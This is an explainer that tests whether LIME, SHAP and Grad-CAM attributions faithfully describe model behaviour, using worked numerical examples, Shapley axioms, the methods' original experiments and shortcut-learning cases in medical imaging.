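# Do LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain model behaviour? The evidence

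## What LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM compute

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes one input, such as a loan application, a sentence or an X-ray, and scores its parts by how much they mattered to the model's output. The methods date from 2016 and 2017 and remain among the most widely used of their kind. Some researchers read the scores as an account of what the model does with the input, while others treat them as a rough guide that is sometimes right.

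People want such methods because modern models are too large for anyone to find the reason for a decision by inspecting them. A credit model may combine a thousand decision trees, and an image classifier has millions of numerical weights. One option is to build only models simple enough to understand directly. The other is to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a prediction created after the model is trained, without changing the model. A post-hoc explanation that gives each input feature one score is called a feature attribution. A feature can be a column of a table, a word, a pixel or a region of an image.

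The simplest attribution comes from taking a feature away and seeing how far the output moves. A small function shows the difficulty:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2$$

Suppose the input is (1,1), and switching a feature off means setting it to 0. The output is 9 with both features on, 2 with only $x_1$ on, 3 with only $x_2$ on and 0 with both off. Switching off $x_1$ therefore lowers the output by 6, and switching off $x_2$ lowers it by 7. These add up to 13, which is 4 more than the output. The extra 4 comes from the last term, the interaction, which disappears when either feature is switched off and is therefore counted twice. Real models contain many interactions, so any method that scores features one by one needs a rule for dividing them between features.

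### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs and no access to its internals. A complicated function may be close to a straight line near one point, so LIME fits a simple model there, called a surrogate model, and presents its coefficients as the explanation.

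1. Describe the input as a row of on/off switches. A text gets one switch per word. An image gets one per superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. With every switch on, the row stands for the input itself.
2. Turn switches off at random, many times over. A word that is off drops out of the text, and a superpixel that is off turns grey.
3. Run the model on each altered input and record the output.
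4. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear function $g$ of the switches to the recorded outputs, so that close samples count for more than distant ones.

In symbols, with $z'$ for a row of switches and $z$ for the altered input it stands for, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

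$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

while using no more than $K$ features. The cap keeps the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues first pick the $K$ features with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then estimate their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

The small function has only four switch settings, so random sampling is unnecessary. Give (1,1) a weight of 1, give (1,0) and (0,1) weights of 0.5, and give (0,0) a weight of 0.1. The best-fitting surrogate, with an intercept, is then

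$$g(z') = -2.67 + 5.2\,z'_1 + 6.2\,z'_2$$

and the LIME scores are 5.2 and 6.2. At the input itself this surrogate predicts 8.73, where the true output is 9. Its worst miss is at (0,0), where it predicts −2.67 and the truth is 0, but with a weight of 0.1 that miss costs little. The scores depend on the weights as well as on the function. Shrink the weight on (0,0) towards nothing and they approach 6 and 7, the same as removing one feature at a time. Make all four weights equal and they fall to 4 and 5. So the width of the neighbourhood, which the user or the software picks, is part of what a LIME score means.

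According to its documentation, LIME also lets the user choose the number of samples and the distance measure. The last step uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks all the coefficients somewhat. For tables, LIME by default splits each numerical column into quartiles, so a feature becomes a statement such as "income is in the top quarter".

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no pattern of greyed-out patches can express that reason. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, even the best linear surrogate may fit badly. They noted that software could measure the surrogate's error on the samples and show it to the user next to the explanation.

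### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a formula for dividing money. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a coalition should split a joint payoff when some of them are worth more together than apart. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For a model with $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

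$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features are added in random order, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The SHAP score of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in output from adding $i$, taken over every possible order.

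Two features can be added in two orders. If $x_1$ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 2, a gain of 2. If it is added second, the output rises from 3 to 9, a gain of 6. The average is 4. For $x_2$, the gains are 3 and 7, and the average is 5. The scores add up to 9, the whole output, because the formula splits the interaction evenly between the two features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that are linear in the on/off switches, only this one has three properties. First, the scores plus a base value equal the model's output, which they call local accuracy. Second, a feature absent from the input scores zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are switched on, that feature's score does not fall. They describe LIME's choice of weights as heuristic and show that it can violate these properties. The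 surrogate above violates local accuracy because it gives 8.73 where the model gives 9.

The proof takes $v$ as given, and $v$ is where the difficulty lies. A credit model cannot run on an application with the income field missing, so someone has to decide what its output is worth when income is unknown. That rule is the value function. Lundberg and Lee defined it as the expected output given the known features. To make it computable, they then allowed a shortcut in which the unknown features vary independently of the known ones. The shortcut has since become known as interventional SHAP, and the version that respects the dependence as conditional SHAP; the two differ when features are correlated. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the interventional rule compactly as

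$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ holds the input's own values for the known features and $X_{\bar S}$ holds random values for the rest. Those random values come from background data, a set of reference inputs. The software copies the known values into every background row, runs the model on each and averages the outputs.

Setting a feature to 0 in the worked example is equivalent to using a background of one row, (0,0). Replacing that row with (1,0) changes the scores from 4 and 5 to 0 and 7. The first feature now scores 0 because it has the same value in the input and in the reference. With a background of two rows, (0,0) and (1,1), the scores are 2 and 2.5, which add up to the difference between the output of 9 and the background average of 4.5. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar case with the function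 $x_1x_2$ and conclude that each answer is valid relative to its own reference. A SHAP score of 4 for income therefore means little unless the reader knows which other applicants the software compared this one with.

The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Twenty features already give more than a million, each needing its own runs of the model. Kernel SHAP, from the same 2017 paper, gets round this by returning to LIME's recipe of sampling switch settings and fitting a weighted linear function. It replaces LIME's distance-based weights with

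$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of switches that are on. With ten features, a setting with one switch on gets 70 times the weight of a setting with five on, and so does a setting with nine on. LIME's weights, by contrast, are highest near the full input and fall away from there. For all switches on and all switches off the formula gives an infinite weight, which in practice forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at those two settings. In the worked example this fixes the intercept at 0 and the sum of the scores at 9, and least squares on the remaining two settings then yields 4 and 5. If Kernel SHAP could use every setting it would reproduce the Shapley formula exactly. On a sample of them it gives an estimate.

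Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, presented Tree SHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees by following the trees' branches. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For one dataset of kidney patients, they estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the values with acceptable accuracy.

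"Exact" here means exact for a given value function, and Tree SHAP has two. According to the SHAP documentation, the interventional setting requires background data, while the alternative uses the number of training rows that went down each branch. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that the interventional algorithm runs by default whenever a user supplies background data. If the features are correlated, two analysts with the same model and the same customer can therefore get different exact answers because only one of them supplied background data.

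### Different numbers for the same prediction

The small function now has three pairs of scores.

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 6 | 7 | 13 | Fall in the output when this feature alone goes to 0 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 5.2 | 6.2 | 11.4 | Slope of the best-fitting linear function around the input |
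| SHAP, with (0,0) as background | 4 | 5 | 9 | Average gain from adding the feature, over all orders |

Every row is correct. The 6 is how far the output would fall if $x_1$ dropped to 0 and nothing else changed. The 4 and 5 divide the 9 points between the features, with nothing left over. A reader who confuses the two might take the SHAP score of 4 to mean that removing $x_1$ will lower the output by 4 points, when it will lower it by 6.

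All three calculations rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, but with more features the ranking can also depend on the calculation used. For the function $3x_1 + 5x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), removing one feature at a time gives scores of 3, 5 and 5 for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. SHAP gives 3, 2.5 and 2.5, which moves $x_1$ from last to first.

Part of the problem is that a single number per feature cannot show interactions separately. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that such a score combines a feature's own effect with its joint effects, and they propose a table of SHAP interaction values to separate them. In the worked example, the table would contain 2 and 3 for the individual features and 4 for their interaction, split into two entries of 2, which is enough to recover the function completely. But the table grows with the square of the number of features, so few people could read one for a model with 300 features.

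### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, image models that slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place. Filters in late layers tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and their maps still show roughly where those things are. Grad-CAM uses these late maps to produce a heatmap, an attribution laid over the image in colour.

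Take the network's score for one class, say "dog", before the last step that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient of that score with respect to a cell of a feature map is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in that cell went up slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all $Z$ cells of map $A^k$ to get one weight for the whole map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

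It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and sets every negative total to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

That last operation is called ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. They found that without it, the heatmaps sometimes spread to objects of other classes.

For example, Grad-CAM might combine two feature maps. The first has a 4 in its top left cell, zeros elsewhere, and an average gradient of 0.5. The second has a 5 in its bottom right cell, zeros elsewhere, and an average gradient of −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, and the ReLU changes the −1 to zero. The heatmap then shows one bright corner and no sign that the opposite corner counted against the class. Averaging the gradients also discards information about where in each map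 the score was sensitive.

Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse. In the networks of the original paper, the last feature maps were 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel block of an image 224 pixels wide. The software enlarges this grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, which creates the soft edges of a typical heatmap. These edges carry no information about the network. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the output of a pixel-level method and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

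If a network averages each feature map and feeds the averages straight into a linear layer, Grad-CAM's weighted maps, before the ReLU, add up to the class score, apart from any constant term. In other networks this is not guaranteed. Sarpong and Commey class Grad-CAM and its relatives as attributions to an intermediate layer, enlarged to the size of the image, which do not generally divide the prediction among the pixels. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, which LIME and Kernel SHAP do not, but it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while LIME may need thousands of runs.

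### Faithful, plausible and useful

People want different things from an explanation, so knowing what a method computes does not settle whether its result is a good one. The literature distinguishes faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Usefulness is whether people do a stated task better with the explanation than without it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

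A medical example shows that an explanation can be faithful, convincing or useful without being the other two. Suppose a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays relies on a metal token that one hospital places in the frame. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) cites a network that used such tokens as a stand-in for how common the disease was at each hospital. A heatmap that highlights the token is faithful, but no radiologist would accept the token as a reason to diagnose pneumonia, and the heatmap may not help her decide whether this patient is ill. A heatmap that highlights a cloudy patch of lung is much more convincing but unfaithful, and it may do harm by making the prediction seem better supported than it is. Now suppose that software ignores the network's workings and highlights the top left corner of the film when the network is probably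 right and the bottom right corner when it is probably wrong. The highlighted corner is neither a convincing reason for the diagnosis nor the network's real one, but a radiologist who has noticed the pattern will make better decisions with it.

The corner trick adapts an example from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). In their version, a text classifier comes with heatmaps that highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these heatmaps than without them, even though the scores are unrelated to how the classifier made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance is not evidence of faithfulness. They also rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need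 the explanation. In their view, many authors blur the distinction, and they give Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper as one example.

An explanation's usefulness depends on who is using it and for what. The heatmap on the metal token may not help the radiologist, but it would be very useful to an engineer looking for faults. A fair test of usefulness compares people who see the model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction, a control called AI-only support. Without this control, a doctor with a prediction and a heatmap may beat a doctor with neither simply because the prediction is good.

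Faithfulness is hard to verify in real cases because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check against. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour close to the input. In the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues observed that a fully faithful explanation would have to describe the entire network, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers measure faithfulness through indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model. For that reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with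 Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

### Where people use them

Günther and colleagues call local post-hoc explanations the most prominent way to explain automated decisions, such as those about loans, university admissions and job interviews. Proposed uses include finding bugs in models, detecting discrimination, telling rejected applicants what they could change and meeting the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act. A misleading score does much more harm to a rejected applicant, who may spend a year improving the wrong thing, than to a developer, who loses an afternoon.

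Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed 36 studies from 2020 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to patient data in imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. SHAP appeared in 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11, with many studies using more than one. Only five mentioned evaluating the explanations or getting feedback from clinicians, and none of those five systematically validated the explanations' faithfulness. None of the 36 studies reported testing its prediction models on external data.

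The review is limited to three databases and publications in English, used only the first 20 Google Scholar results for each query, and describes published research, which may differ from the systems hospitals have bought. Still, the individual studies show what researchers usually offer instead of testing whether the explanations are faithful. One team trained a network on 12,446 CT images of kidneys and applied all three methods to it, but reported only how well the network classified the images, with no quantitative test of the explanations. A breast cancer study used SHAP to confirm that medically sensible variables, such as tumour size, drove the predictions. This tests whether the scores agree with what doctors expect, which an unfaithful method could also achieve.

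A study of Parkinson's disease shows how little such a check can rule out. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted areas well beyond the striatum, the part of the brain where specialists normally look for the disease on this kind of scan. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the network had picked up wider effects of the illness. They may be right, but heatmaps confined to the striatum would also have counted in the network's favour, and neither reading tests whether the heatmaps describe the network correctly.

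## The case that these methods explain model behaviour

Proponents of these methods have better arguments than heatmaps that match a doctor's expectations, which are weak evidence of faithfulness. SHAP is supported by a uniqueness proof, and its scores are exactly right for some models. LIME and SHAP also fit a common framework that defines what each method is meant to compute. Grad-CAM has less theoretical support, so the case for it depends mostly on experiments.

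### Four requirements with one solution

The proof concerns rules that turn a value function $v$ into scores $\phi_i$. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives four requirements, or axioms, for such a rule:

- Efficiency, also called completeness: the scores add up to the whole change in output, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every set $S$ containing neither feature, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
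- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four. The earlier example, $2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at (1,1) with (0,0) as background, shows why. Linearity lets us score the three terms separately. In the term $2x_1$, the feature $x_2$ is a null player and scores 0, so efficiency gives the whole 2 to $x_1$. By the same argument, the 3 goes to $x_2$. In the last term the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry splits the 4 evenly. The totals are 4 and 5, as before, and no other scores would satisfy all four. Every value function is a sum of terms like these, one for each group of features, so the argument works for any number of features.

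Dropping an axiom brings the choice back. Removing one feature at a time, for instance, satisfies every axiom except efficiency.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula in a different way. They adapted a 1985 proof by the economist Peyton Young that replaces linearity and the null-player property with consistency, the requirement that a feature's score never fall when its contribution grows. They argued that symmetry was redundant in their setting, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, keeps a restricted form of symmetry as a condition for proving uniqueness.

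*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of what goes wrong without consistency. A decision tree puts a patient's disease risk at 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and at 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20. Saabas's older method follows the patient down the tree and credits each change in expected risk to the symptom tested at that point. For a patient with both symptoms, the tree tests fever first, which raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and then cough, which raises it to 80, so fever scores 20 and cough scores 40.

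A new model is the same except that a cough always adds 10 points. Its tree tests cough first, and the expected risk goes from 25 to 50 to 90. Cough now scores 25 and fever 40, so the score for cough has fallen although the model relies on it more. SHAP gives the two symptoms 30 each in the old model, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the new one.

Sarpong and Commey defend axioms by arguing that they are theorems about a method and hold on every dataset, whereas a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to the next. But the guarantees depend on the value function. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a feature that the model ignores always scores zero under interventional SHAP but may not under conditional SHAP. If postcode and income are correlated, learning the postcode changes the expected income, and therefore the expected output,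 even if the model never uses the postcode. Critics also dispute whether rules for dividing a payoff are the right requirements for an explanation.

### Exact answers for simple models

For some models, there is a known right answer to compare the scores with. One such class is generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and contain no interactions. Suppose a credit model adds 12 points for this applicant's income, and the income curve averages 7 points over the background data. Under interventional SHAP, adding income to any set of known features raises the output by 5, whatever else is in the set. The average over all orders is therefore also 5. In general,

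$$f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

and if an analyst plots the scores of many applicants against their incomes, the points trace the model's income curve, shifted by a constant.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved that interventional SHAP recovers each feature's effect in an additive model, even if the features are strongly dependent. Conditional SHAP does so only if the features are independent. To test whether the software matches the theorem, they trained an additive model on census data about commuting and ran Kernel SHAP with default settings. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its abrupt steps.

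Their result extends to models with interactions if the explanation also scores groups of features. Scores for groups of up to $n$ features recover any model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features. In a test on artificial functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but not estimate it precisely.

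How widely this applies depends on the model. On four tabular datasets, additive models without interactions were fairly close in accuracy to boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. But the more complicated models often used interactions among many features, even when these improved accuracy little or not at all, and a single score per feature cannot fully describe such models. Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley values suit every function. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth.

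Tree SHAP computes exact scores for tree models that do not vary from run to run, so SHAP's proponents can at least rule out sampling error for these models. Linearity makes the scores easier to compute, because the scores for a sum of trees are the sums of the scores for each tree. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

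That speed makes it possible to explain every prediction in a dataset. In their 2019 paper on Tree SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues used this to look for faults in a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They trained it on the first year of data from 147,000 procedures and simulated its use over the next three years, applying SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but it clearly changed the SHAP plot for room 6. Another plot helped them find a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that they had not known about. They compared the plots only with the model's overall error, so the study does not show how well simpler checks on each column would have worked.

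### A common framework for LIME, SHAP and gradients

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a defence that also covers LIME. They show that eight methods solve the same kind of problem. Each finds the linear function $g$ that best imitates the model $f$ over some set of variations $\xi$ on the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

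The methods differ in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ they draw the variations from and in the loss $\ell$ that measures the mismatch. Five of the eight methods are enough to show the pattern.

| Method | How it varies the input | What the linear function should match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches features off, with most weight on small changes | The model's outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | The model's outputs |
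| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to every feature | The model's gradients |
| Plain gradient | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | The model's gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input between zero and its full value | The model's gradients |

On this view, two methods can disagree about a prediction without either being wrong. Han and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem that supports this. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least $d$. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a particular neighbourhood. A gradient method suits someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes, while LIME or Kernel SHAP suits someone who wants to know how removing words from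 a text affects it.

The framework also yields a test. If the model is linear, the explanation should return the model's weights. For $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 5$, the gradient is 3, while LIME and Kernel SHAP, with "off" meaning 0, return 15. The 15 correctly measures how much the feature adds compared with zero, but it isn't the model's weight. Switching features off can also miss a dependence. The function $\sin(\pi x)$ is 0 both at $x = 1$ and at $x = 0$, so LIME finds no effect although the slope at 1 is about −3.1. Han and colleagues therefore recommend LIME and Kernel SHAP for binary inputs, such as words that are present or absent, and methods such as SmoothGrad for continuous ones. Many columns in a typical table are continuous, so the recommendation of Kernel SHAP doesn't extend to them.

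In an experiment on a neural network that predicts life expectancy, the methods that performed best depended on the neighbourhood used to test them. Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed, with less change counting as better. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the best methods when they set those features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added random noise instead. A method can therefore score well on a test of faithfulness merely because the method and the test vary the input in the same way.

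Bordt and von Luxburg object that Shapley values are not local approximations, because they do not depend on how the model behaves immediately around the input. The dispute is largely about what "local" means. Kernel SHAP does fit a linear function, but it uses versions of the input with different combinations of features switched off, and some of these lie far from the original. Under either meaning, readers who take a SHAP score for the effect of a small change will be misled.

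This framework does not support the case for Grad-CAM, which Han and colleagues exclude because it does not meet their condition that an explanation should recover a simple model.

### The original experiments

The papers that introduced the three methods also tested them, on models from 2017 or earlier. In the most direct test of faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited both so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME, also limited to ten words, found over 90% of the words that the models used. This is good evidence, though only for models that people could have understood without LIME, and it doesn't show whether LIME's scores for those words had the right size or order.

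In the next experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from raw newsgroup posts and relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" in the header. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. The other had learned from a cleaned version of the posts and scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests. The workers saw explanations from both classifiers, with 100 workers for each way of producing and selecting the explanations. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages, even though it had the lower held-out accuracy. They did best with LIME and an algorithm that chose varied examples, but a simpler method of removing influential words also worked well. Every group saw explanations, so the study did not measure how well people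 would have chosen from the texts and predictions alone.

Other crowd workers then tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words in its LIME explanations for deletion. After three rounds, which took each worker under 11 minutes in total on average, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. This experiment also had no comparison group working without explanations.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snowy. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without LIME explanations and then with them.

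| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly drew attention to the snow. But the same students answered twice, and no comparison group answered a second time without explanations. The students also never saw a reliable classifier, so their loss of trust might partly reflect a general suspicion of any classifier whose explanations highlight the background. Later studies test such effects with better controls.

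Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with the way people divide credit. In one story, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 on a quiz and jointly earned the highest score in dollars, $5. SHAP divides this into $3, $2 and $0. In another, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone but 2 with both, and SHAP gives each symptom 1. The most common answers, from 52 people for the quiz and 30 for the sickness score, agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the rival methods. In the 2018 study, Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide the 60-point rise in risk from the fever-and-cough tree, and the most common answer was SHAP's even split.

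Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should agree with the one given by people who understand the model, which is reasonable when the model is a rule that fits in one sentence. Such agreement shows that many people find SHAP's way of dividing credit natural, but it does not test whether SHAP scores describe a model that nobody understands. Another of their experiments came closer to testing this. They used each method's scores to choose pixels to erase from handwritten 8s so that a network would read them as 3s. Over 20 images, better estimates of the SHAP values changed the network's output more.

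Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on photographs containing two kinds of object, making a visualization for each kind. They asked 43 crowd workers which of the two objects each visualization showed. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, against 44.44% with guided backpropagation, the pixel-level method on which it builds. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM beat chance by about 11 points, less than its 17-point lead over guided backpropagation.

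Another 54 workers compared two networks, one known to be more accurate, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring the more accurate one. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Workers therefore tended to favour the more accurate network even though both had made the same predictions, but guided backpropagation produced most of this effect without Grad-CAM. Both studies tested the sharper Guided Grad-CAM images, not the plain heatmaps that most people now use.

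Selvaraju and colleagues checked the faithfulness of the plain Grad-CAM heatmaps. They covered patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared the changes with each heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Grad-CAM did better than the alternatives they tried, but its agreement with the covering test was weak.

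The Grad-CAM paper's most persuasive example is a network that classified people in photographs as doctors or nurses. It was right on only 82% of a balanced test set, and the heatmaps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. This led the researchers to a real fault in the training images, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement does not confirm that the heatmaps were accurate, though, because balancing the images would probably have raised accuracy regardless of what the heatmaps highlighted.

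## The case that they are heuristics, and the case for replacing them

In the doctor-and-nurse example, the heatmaps gave the researchers an idea they could check by counting photographs. Some researchers defend attribution methods in general as heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to test next. If an attribution points to the wrong feature, a test on the model should expose the mistake. Some critics think heuristics aren't good enough for decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, and want to replace the methods there.

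### Attributions as hypotheses

The best example of the heuristic view is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). They trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, copying the design of several published systems. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and the negative images came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference between the two collections to predict the disease. They did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

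To find out what the networks had learned, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that compares the image with many reference images. Like the three methods discussed here, it gives each part of the image a score. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, the image edges, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

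The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

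They also trained a separate pair of networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, but they frequently changed the markers and image borders too. The case for a shortcut therefore rests on several kinds of evidence, and the heatmaps mainly helped narrow the search. The markers could also be found without heatmaps, because they differ visibly between the average images of the collections.

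The weakness of the heuristic view is that a test can only catch an attribution that points to the wrong thing. If the attribution leaves out the real shortcut, nobody will think to test for it. Trying the model at another hospital may also miss the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one dataset to the other, so a network could use them and still appear to generalize.

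*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not show how the phenomenon works. A model might predict an illness from a harmless by-product of it, and a faithful explanation would then name the by-product. The paper concludes that such explanations can supply hypotheses, which scientists must check against theory or experiments. Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), compares explanations to the simplified models common in science, which can be informative if their users admit the models' limits and test their implications.

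Researchers who accept the heuristic view do not always act on it. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, built a system that classified about 99% of its test images correctly. On average, 95% of Grad-CAM's highlighting fell inside the cell. They call Grad-CAM "an indicator of plausibility" and say it does not show how the system reached its prediction. But they also write that the heatmaps increased their confidence that the model had learned genuine features of blood cells. None of the nine measures they computed for the heatmaps involved altering an image to see whether the prediction changed.

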